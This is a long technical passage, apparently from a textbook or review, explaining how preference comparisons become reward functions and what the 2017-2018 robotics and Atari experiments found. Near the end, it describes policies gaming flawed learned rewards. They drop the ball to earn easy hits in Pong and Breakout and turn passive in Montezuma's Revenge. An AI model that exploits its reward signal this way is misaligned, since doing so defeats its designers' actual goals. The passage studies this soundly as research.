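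In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it. The two-module robot can't make that plan because the module that chooses its actions can't ask questions.

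The single module can also identify which questions matter, because it predicts what the robot is likely to be doing. A household robot that only wants to pin down the reward function might ask when you like to eat dinner, what colour you would paint the house, and where you would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. All your answers would be informative about your preferences, but the robot is unlikely to need the last one. A robot with the single module can also learn without asking, for instance by noticing during the baking that someone is collecting ingredients and fetching the mixing bowl.

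The two designs are equivalent if all the communication happens before any action. Alternating between learning and acting, for example ten steps of each at a time, doesn't restore the benefits if the modules operate independently. The 2017 system, which learns and acts in parallel, looks closest to this alternating design.

Shah was comparing ideal systems, and said the paper didn't consider how to build one. He also distinguished how people train a system from what it does once trained. Human feedback could in principle produce a policy that behaves like the pie robot, if labelers saw it asking good questions and rewarded it. Training only on comparisons therefore doesn't rule out a policy that asks questions, but nothing in the 2017 set-up would produce one.

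### Attempts at larger games

Assistance games had little influence on practice for several years. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the first author's retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), attributes this to formalisms that were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, according to the retrospective, training a reward model on preferences had become the default, in a "much cruder form" with no person acting alongside the system.

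The 2019 paper tried to relax the assumption that people know their own reward. For example, you may not know whether you like durian until you have eaten some. In simulations where the "person" was a program still learning which option gave the most reward, a robot's help improved results for most of these learners. But if the robot treated every choice as an informed one, the results could be worse than with no robot.

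*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made the largest jump in scale, from fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier experiments to more than $10^{400}$. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Each correct placement or removal earns both of them a point, and each mistake loses them one.

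PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO variant built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search method adapted from the Go program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to explore possible sequences of moves and choose an action. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

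The choice of how to simulate the person mattered a great deal. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers did better with a model that combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. They then compared the resulting assistant with one fine-tuned to copy an expert helper, first in simulation and then with 16 participants, who rated each helper out of 5.

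| Helper | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of house built by the helper | Participants' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on an expert's actions | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others. This is a good result for assistance games, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human comparisons, because they thought single actions, such as a step to the left, would be too hard to judge. The assistant also can't ask questions, so the experiment tests learning from behaviour and provides little evidence about the tea problem.

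In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. This is a worst-case limit, and the pair may do much better in particular games.

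For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a game in which the actions are chat messages. One model plays a person with a task in mind, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. They argue that the usual training discourages clarifying questions because labelers compare single replies, and a question rarely looks like the most helpful reply, even though it can make the whole conversation more helpful.

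Several newer papers build systems along these lines but represent the cost of a question differently. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) states the cost in the prompt, so that one trained model can ask more or less readily as it changes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the drinks example. Its cost function includes the user's effort to read and answer a question and the harm of a wrong action, which the agent weighs against what it expects to learn. The agent's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests, since no real assistant would have a perfect model of its user.

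*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats the burden of answering questions as a limit on the user's patience. The researchers remove some details from a complete request, let the assistant question a simulated user, and reward it for the share of missing details that its final answer gets right. They also ran a study in which each participant worked through six target images, three with the trained assistant and three with the original model. Both assistants had to ask as many questions as the participant would allow, up to 15. The study therefore compares how well the two models choose their questions, but not how well they decide whether to ask any.

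## How answers become a reward function

In the 2017 experiments, labelers only compared pairs of clips, but training the policy required a reward for every step it took, including millions of steps that no labeler saw. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the reward function that made the labelers' choices most likely.

### What the labeler saw and what the program kept

Labelers pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it, ignoring how many lives the player had left or how it had got into trouble. If the player was already dead when the clip began, the clip counted as average play. The reviewer had worried that labelers would judge the player's prospects at the end of a clip rather than the reward within it. Labelers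 who followed these rules would judge the reward, but nobody knows how strictly they followed them.

The answers "tie" and "can't tell" were for different situations. In the pendulum task, the answer was "tie" if both clips showed a fallen pendulum and "can't tell" if the pendulum had left the screen.

The program stored each pair of clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, with two numbers, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. These were 1 and 0 if the labeler chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and one half each if they called it a tie. The program discarded every "can't tell" answer, so the reward model learned nothing from the clips that confused people, although it still had to give a reward when the policy reached such situations.

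### From rewards to a probability

The reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that assigns a number to each step. For the simulated robots, it was small, with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, its input was the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. These passed through four convolutional layers (the usual kind for images) and a layer of 64 units to a single output.

To predict a labeler's choice, the program adds up the rewards of all the steps in each clip. If the totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first clip is

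$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. If two clips have total rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives the higher clip 95%. All steps in a clip count equally, which assumes the labeler doesn't care whether the good part comes early or late.

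As the gap grows, the formula approaches certainty, but people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. The prediction becomes

$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

which lowers the 73% to 71% and can never exceed 95%. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept this allowance when they extended the method, and put the rate of labeling mistakes in their own experiments at 5 to 10%. Someone who answers at random one time in ten is wrong one time in twenty, so the allowance was, if anything, a little small.

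### The loss

The network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1) \log p + \mu(2) \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

The sum runs over all stored pairs, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first clip. If the clips' reward totals are 2 and 1, and we ignore the allowance for random answers, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training reduces the loss by raising the rewards in the chosen clip and lowering those in the other.

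The allowance matters most when the two totals are far apart and the labeler presses the wrong key. If the totals differ by 10, that answer adds 10 to the loss without the allowance and about 3 with it. Without the allowance, a few slips could distort the whole reward function.

An answer doesn't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip decided it, so at first every step in the chosen clip gets some of the credit. The network can learn which steps matter only from many comparisons, in which crashes appear mostly in rejected clips while uneventful play appears in both chosen and rejected ones.

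A tie trains the reward model to bring the two totals together, but the loss on a tie is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, even when they are equal. The lowest possible loss therefore depends on how many ties there are. Ibarz and colleagues found many in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where most clips contain no points. A reward model with a high loss can still be useful. The worst fit was in the racing game Enduro, with a loss more than four times the minimum, yet the policy learned to race well. Enduro awards points continuously, so the program that supplied the synthetic labels nearly always labeled one clip as better, even when the two were almost identical. The reward model missed these tiny differences but did learn that crashes are bad.

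### Guarding against too few answers

A few thousand answers are so little data that a neural network can memorise them and still predict new ones badly. Christiano and colleagues added several measures to prevent this.

The reward is the average output of three networks, which evens out some of the individual networks' errors. Each network was trained on its own set of answers, drawn at random with replacement from the stored ones, so some answers appeared more than once in a set and others not at all. Each network's output was rescaled separately before averaging.

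For each network they also held back a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%, to test its predictions. Drawing with replacement leaves out about that share anyway. To discourage memorising, they penalised large weights, raising the penalty when the loss on the held-back answers exceeded 1.5 times the loss on the training answers and lowering it when the ratio fell below 1.1. On some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

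Ibarz and colleagues kept most of this but used a single network. They added noise to the images, and a penalty on large rewards.

### Why only differences count

The answers can't determine the reward's zero point. If you add 5 to the reward for every step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 125, which leaves the gap between them and every predicted choice unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward would matter if the policy could end an episode. If the constant made every reward positive, the policy would learn to make the episode last as long as possible, and if every reward were negative, it would learn to end the episode quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings to avoid giving away the goal, which also meant that an added constant had no effect on which policy was best.

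Multiplying all the rewards by 2 changes the predictions. A gap of 1 becomes 2, and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. But the scale that best fits the answers reflects how consistently people choose, so it doesn't show how large the rewards should be for training a policy. Christiano and colleagues treated the scale as arbitrary, shifting the reward model's output to an average of zero and fixing its standard deviation at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues chose the same 0.05 by trial and error and found that it mattered for keeping training stable.

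Inconsistency in people's answers can be useful. A labeler will probably choose a clip worth 100 points over one worth 10 more reliably than a clip worth 11 over one worth 10, and the formula turns that greater reliability into a larger gap in reward. Synthetic labels lose this information because the program picks the higher-scoring clip every time. Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that the model can then learn the difference only from comparisons with clips that fall in between, such as one worth 50 points, which is chosen over the 11 but not over the 100.

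How often people choose one option over another can also be a misleading guide to how much they value it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two kinds of action, A and B. A labeler always values A at 1. They value B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though the labeler values B at 4 on average.

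### What changed for text

Ziegler and colleagues gave one score, $r(x, y)$, to a whole passage $y$ written in response to a text $x$, so there were no steps to add up. Labelers chose the best of four passages, which spread the effort of reading $x$ over more options. They had no key for a tie or for "can't tell". The formula extends easily to four options. If the labeler picks passage $b$, the loss is

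$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}\right]$$

With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first passage has a 48% chance of winning and each of the others about 17%. As with two options, it is 2.7 times as likely to win as any other single passage, but there are now three alternatives instead of one. The paper's version of this formula lacks the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimising that expression would lower the score of the chosen passage.

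Again, only differences between scores matter, and only between passages written for the same text. You could add 5 to the score of every summary of one article without changing any predicted choice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point in general form. So if a summary of one article scores 2 and a summary of another scores 1, you can't tell from the comparisons alone which summary is better. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the overall scale by giving the original language model's passages a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

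The largest change was the reward model's starting point. The Atari network had started from scratch and learned to interpret images while it learned what people liked. A text network trained from scratch would have had to learn English from at most 60,000 answers, so Ziegler and colleagues began with a copy of the language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million adjustable weights. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a randomly initialised one that turns the model's internal summary of the text into a single score. In each run, they trained on the answers only once, to keep the model from memorising them. Whenever they collected more answers, they started again from the original language model and trained on everything collected so far.

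The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the most common basis for reward models, which usually add a single output to a language model.

### Failed attempts to share weights

A policy and its reward model have to learn many of the same things, and it seems wasteful to learn them twice. In Atari, both have to recognise ships and balls, and in summarisation, both have to understand the article.

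Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, and also copying weights from the policy to the reward model. Both attempts destabilised training, and they don't explain why. Using layers from a network already trained to recognise photographs helped a little in a few games.

Ziegler and colleagues had another reason to try sharing one network between the reward model and the policy. If the reward model learned everything the policy learned, it might stay strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. Sharing would also have saved computation. They tried several times without success, and blamed the imbalance in the data. They had at most 60,000 answers for the reward model but 2 million episodes, each a single passage, for the policy, so a shared network would spend most of its training on the policy's task. To keep it good at predicting answers, they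 would have had to train it on the same answers many times, and it would have memorised them.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by equalizing the amounts of data. It is consistent with what did work, which was starting both networks from the same language model. Each network can then use what that model has already learned, and neither interferes with the other afterward.

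### Does one reward explain the answers?

The method assumes that all the answers come from a single reward function plus random error. Casper and colleagues call this "doubly-misspecified" because, in their view, a single reward function can't properly represent one person's values, let alone those of many different people.

Even the simplest task in the 2017 experiments could break the assumption. Labelers for Hopper, the one-legged robot, were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right and, if the two were "roughly tied", the one in which it was higher. Suppose it moves 10 cm in clip A, 11 cm in B and 12 cm in C, but is highest in A and lowest in C. A labeler who can't see a 1 cm difference prefers A to B and B to C because of the height, but notices the 2 cm difference between A and C and prefers C to A. No three numbers can match these preferences, because A would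 have to be above B, B above C, and C above A.

Judgements of text can produce such cycles in more ways because quality has more dimensions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who ranks three sentences by grammar in two comparisons and by fluency in the third. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labelers often had to choose between summaries with different faults, such as an inaccurate one and a repetitive one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes how to build cycles from real ratings of chatbot answers by deciding each comparison by a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. This shows that the conditions for cycles exist, but not how often people produce them.

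Bradley-Terry constrains the percentages as well as ruling out cycles. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the condition as a test in which the log odds of the comparisons around any loop must sum to zero. The paper argues that answers will generally fail this test if people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. A labeler who always favors a familiar format can still pass because their answers are consistent, and the reward model will learn the habit as if it were a considered judgement.

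With several labelers, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even if each person is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no such cycles. They also proved that with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows.

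A single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, so the result may be less damaging to reward models than it sounds. The theorem also assumes that a probability model generates labelers' rankings at random, so we can't use it to estimate how many cycles real labelers produce. Measurements would help. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested whether judges' preferences between long answers were transitive, but the judges were language models rather than people.

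*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on plain disagreement. The researchers examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. After setting aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found that people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They classified samples of these disagreements by hand, and more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, people disagreed over two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements in the two datasets. The researchers agreed only moderately well with one another on the classifications,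 so these shares are rough, but careless labeling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

Bradley-Terry can express a 60 to 40 split as a small gap in reward, but the gap is the same whether the two answers are nearly identical or people have strong, opposing preferences. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models produced gaps about as large on pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual answer instead of the majority's choice didn't solve the problem.

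Collecting more pairs won't solve this either. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise answers alone can't reveal which types of people gave them, and that researchers would need rankings of at least three responses to identify those types.

### What the model learns when no reward fits

Training produces a reward function even if no reward explains people's answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the loss in that case gives the closest Bradley-Terry fit, averaged over the pairs that people compared. If some reward does explain the answers, a flexible enough model with enough data will recover the right probabilities.

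The learned reward depends on which comparisons people make as well as on what they prefer. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same reward, so the model predicts that people will have no preference in any pair. If nobody compares A with C, the closest fit ranks A above B and B above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C by four to one, when they actually prefer C.

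Developers of reward models know about this and mostly accept it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive, especially between near ties and on subjective tasks, and uses Bradley-Terry as a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its pipeline checks for cycles in the answers, then corrects or gives less weight to answers that contradict a trusted reward model. This probably removes many mistakes, but it may also remove real disagreement, and it makes the remaining answers look more consistent than people are.

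The alternatives do not reduce each answer to a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at telling divided opinion from agreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with models that predict both an average and a spread. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part that forms cycles. Nash learning from human feedback directly predicts the winner of each pair and trains a policy whose answers tend to beat a rival policy's.

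None of these difficulties affects the synthetic labels in the robot and Atari experiments, because every answer there is based on a single known score.

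## What the experiments in simulated robotics and Atari found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. For each one, they trained policies on people's answers (700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game), on synthetic labels, and on the true reward, and compared the scores.

### Removing hints about the goal

Hiding the score doesn't fully hide the goal if the episode ends when the policy fails or succeeds. In CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls. The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of training, note that a program can solve CartPole by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. If the reward is positive at every step, the policy will keep the pole up to prolong the episode. In Mountain Car, the episode ends when the car reaches the top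 of the hill, so a negative reward at every step will lead the policy to get there.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that expose this problem. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A program that assigns negative rewards regardless of the data it has seen will look excellent on the −1 task and terrible on the +1 task.

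In the standard robot tasks, an episode can end early, for instance when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and added a penalty for falling to the true reward, so the policy had to learn about the penalty from the answers. The Atari games restarted without any signal to the policy, so its training became one continuous episode. The program that supplied synthetic labels treated the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong. The imitation library now stops with an error by default if someone runs the method on episodes of varying length.

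This precaution can change the task. When Ibarz and colleagues took it again in 2018, their policy for Seaquest, a submarine game, never learned to surface for air, because running out brought only a small penalty and the policy gained more by spending the time shooting. Even with an expert's demonstrations to learn from, it scored about 500, while the expert averaged 74,374. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. But some of the shortfall came from how the researchers set up the test.

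### The robots

With 700 synthetic labels, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers.

Human answers ranged from about half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. Contractors who had never seen the tasks before answered the questions for all but two of them. They took three to five seconds per question on average, so 700 answers took less than an hour. One of the researchers answered for the other two tasks because time was short. These were Reacher, in which a robot arm has to keep its tip near a target, and Cheetah, a running robot. Progress on the Hopper task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

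On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked significantly better than synthetic labels. Labelers were asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Ant's programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

The researchers wrote that instruction, so the result doesn't show that the contractors had an insight the programmers lacked. A program following the same rule might have done as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The experiment does suggest that "first stand up, then run" is easier to express in a sentence than in a weighted sum, where someone has to decide how much to penalize a fall relative to the reward for speed.

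### How a learned reward can beat the true one

One reviewer for NIPS 2017 found it "highly unexpected" that synthetic labels could beat the reward they were based on. The reviewer expected the labels to do strictly worse because they contain less information than the reward, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

Christiano and colleagues thought the learned reward might be better *shaped*, meaning that it rewards progress before the real payoff arrives. With human labelers, it is fairly easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a labeler counts the reward earned in a clip and also how much the player's prospects improve. If $V(s)$ is the value of a situation $s$ (the total reward likely to follow from it), the labeler judges a clip of $k$ steps by

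$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V(s_k) - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big( r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \big)$$

The right-hand side is a sum over steps, which matches the form of the reward model, so the model can fit these preferences by giving each step its ordinary reward plus the change in value. The policy then receives reward as soon as it reaches a promising position. Over a long stretch of play, the changes in value cancel except for the first and last terms, so the policy can't gain by entering and leaving the same good position. The best way to play stays almost the same but becomes easier to find.

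People may judge clips this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the usual summed-reward formula with one based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret predicted people's choices better, and changes in value carried information that summed reward missed. The researchers left tests with deep networks to future work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls the model in the equation "change-in-expected-return" and reports that it too fitted the human data better than summed reward. The paper also notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes learning simpler.

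This can't explain the synthetic labels, because the program counts only the reward inside the clip. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model learns to give positive reward to behaviour that usually precedes high rewards. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced part of the work as a side project, noticed something like this in Pong. According to the notes accompanying Rahtz's code, the predicted reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the policy hit the ball, even though the labels came from a program that counted only points. Christiano and colleagues also mentioned more mundane explanations, such as small changes in the scale of the rewards. They ran no experiment to decide between these explanations, so the reviewer's objection remains unanswered.

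### The seven games

The Atari games were harder than the simulated robotics tasks. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to the policy trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, policies trained on synthetic labels got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached that level, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

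On most games, 5,500 human answers did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that human answers may have done worse because labelers made mistakes, different contractors working on the same run judged differently, or contractors worked at uneven rates. If a contractor answers a large batch of questions in an hour, all those answers concern what the policy was doing in that hour.

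In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, whereas one trained on 5,500 synthetic labels scored about 13,000. Christiano and colleagues thought people might have found the short clips confusing to judge.

Later work on Qbert by Ibarz and colleagues was more encouraging. Their human labelers also missed fine distinctions, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. But the learned reward agreed well with the game's score when the researchers added it up over 1,000 steps instead of 25. Their policy also learned from demonstrations, which helped a great deal in this game.

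In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score. A policy that presses buttons at random seldom overtakes another car, so A3C, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used, learned little from the score or from synthetic labels. People, however, tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman. They were also blunter than the paper about the failures, saying the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

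The human labelers' advantage in Enduro depended on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with DQN, an older method that learns to estimate the value of each possible action. With synthetic labels alone, DQN scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where A3C had scored 0. So the labelers in 2017 were making up for A3C's poor exploration, and DQN could score without their help. In BeamRider, though, DQN scored only about 3,000, while A3C had scored about 10,000. It is hard to tell from these experiments how good human answers are in general, because the same answers can be worth much more to one algorithm than to another.

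### Behaviours with no programmed score

The Hopper backflip took 900 comparisons and, OpenAI reported, about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time. Christiano and colleagues taught two other behaviours in a similar way, again answering the questions themselves.

In under an hour, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach the simulated robot Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. They used roughly 1,300 to teach a policy in the Atari game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the episode but did less well when the background changed.

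Keeping level with other cars in Enduro is a useful demonstration because the game rewards overtaking, so a policy that had somehow learned from the programmed score would overtake. Rahtz reproduced the behaviour with human answers in about two and a half hours, using a version of the game with a time limit so that the weather never changed.

Rahtz also wondered how much the reward model had learned. In Enduro, the person answering ends up judging examples of nearly every position a car can occupy on the track, so a neural network might do well by remembering those examples. Rahtz suggested trying a much simpler model that looks up the most similar clip and uses its rank as the reward. If that worked, success at keeping level with other cars would be little evidence of how well the method works in situations that nobody has judged.

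### Single runs and their cost

Each human result in the 2017 paper comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games. This matters because reinforcement learning can give very different results when only its starting random numbers change.

One of the test tasks in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) was to move a dot to the centre of a square. Rahtz found settings that worked, but when three copies ran with them, only one succeeded. Correcting a mistake in how the reward model switched off random units also broke training completely, although the model predicted the answers as accurately as before.

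A single run is therefore weak evidence that human answers work better than a program's on Ant or worse on Qbert. The overall pattern is more convincing, since human answers produced substantial learning on most of 15 different tasks.

The paper estimates that teaching a game costs $25 in computing and $36 in labour, but this covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on rented computing over eight months, and also used a university's machines for free. Most of his working time went on finding bugs. Once the system worked, a Pong run cost about $5. The paper's estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of teaching one more task, but not to the cost of getting such a system working.

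### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Comparisons are a poor way to guide a policy's exploration. If random play never reaches anything interesting, the labeler has no useful clips to compare. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations from an expert game tester.

They used six of the earlier games, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are very hard to explore without help. Training went as follows:

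1. The policy learned to copy the demonstrations.
2. It played on its own, and a labeler compared up to 500 pairs of clips from that play.
3. The reward model learned from those answers, and the policy went through the demonstrations again with the predicted rewards attached.
4. The policy then played 100,000 steps at a time, with new comparisons and more training of the reward model between rounds, for 500 rounds.

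The demonstrations stayed in the policy's memory throughout training, and an extra term in the training loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of the alternatives. In some runs, the researchers added comparisons without asking people for more labels. They paired clips of the policy's early play with clips of the expert's and marked the expert's as better.

The experiments compared four amounts of feedback, from 1,133 to 6,800 labels. In most experiments, the labels were synthetic, meaning a program supplied them. The table gives approximate scores for runs with 6,800 synthetic labels. The runs that combined demonstrations and comparisons also used the free labels.

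| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
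| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress without demonstrations. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help unless the policy had demonstrations too. In Qbert, the policy did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference.

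Demonstrations can also make a policy worse. The expert was mediocre at Enduro, and the policy did worse with those demonstrations than without them. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. The expert never did this, so the labels generated automatically from the demonstrations trained the reward model to score weaker play higher.

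The researchers report beating pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. In their results section, they give a more generous count that includes every game except Private Eye. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included. Those labels probably helped because they always marked one clip as better, while most comparisons of the policy's own clips in that game end in a tie.

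The paper also claims superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, but the human scores used for comparison in those games were low. In Pong, the human expert lost to the computer opponent by eight points on average. In most of the other games, the policy scored far below the expert. In several of those, a policy trained on the true score did too.

One reviewer for NIPS (2018) asked whether labelers would be more useful recording more demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found that half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. At the speed the games ran, the demonstrations took about 12 to 84 minutes per game, while 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours. They estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. So it seems sensible to record a few good games first and spend the remaining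 hours on comparisons, at least where the expert plays well.

### How labelers trapped the policy

Ibarz and colleagues thought people might be especially useful in games that are hard to explore, because a labeler can see which direction looks promising and favour clips in which the agent heads that way. The labels showed that people did this, but their answers created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the policy in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

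Pong and Breakout are the clearest cases of labelers' choices going wrong. Labelers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, which seems sensible because a player has to hit the ball to score. This priority sometimes made it worthwhile for the policy to drop the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

Under the earlier formula, if a hit earns reward because it improves the player's prospects, losing the ball should take that reward away. A labeler who praises hits without penalising misses just as heavily creates a bonus that the policy can collect repeatedly. To avoid this, labelers would have to judge gains and losses consistently across thousands of clips, including clips that show only one side of the exchange.

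In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, labelers marked down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The policy became passive, presumably because a player who does nothing rarely dies. Labeling errors were also a problem. When the researchers added random errors to synthetic labels at about the rate of their human labelers, the errors did considerable harm in this game but little in most others.

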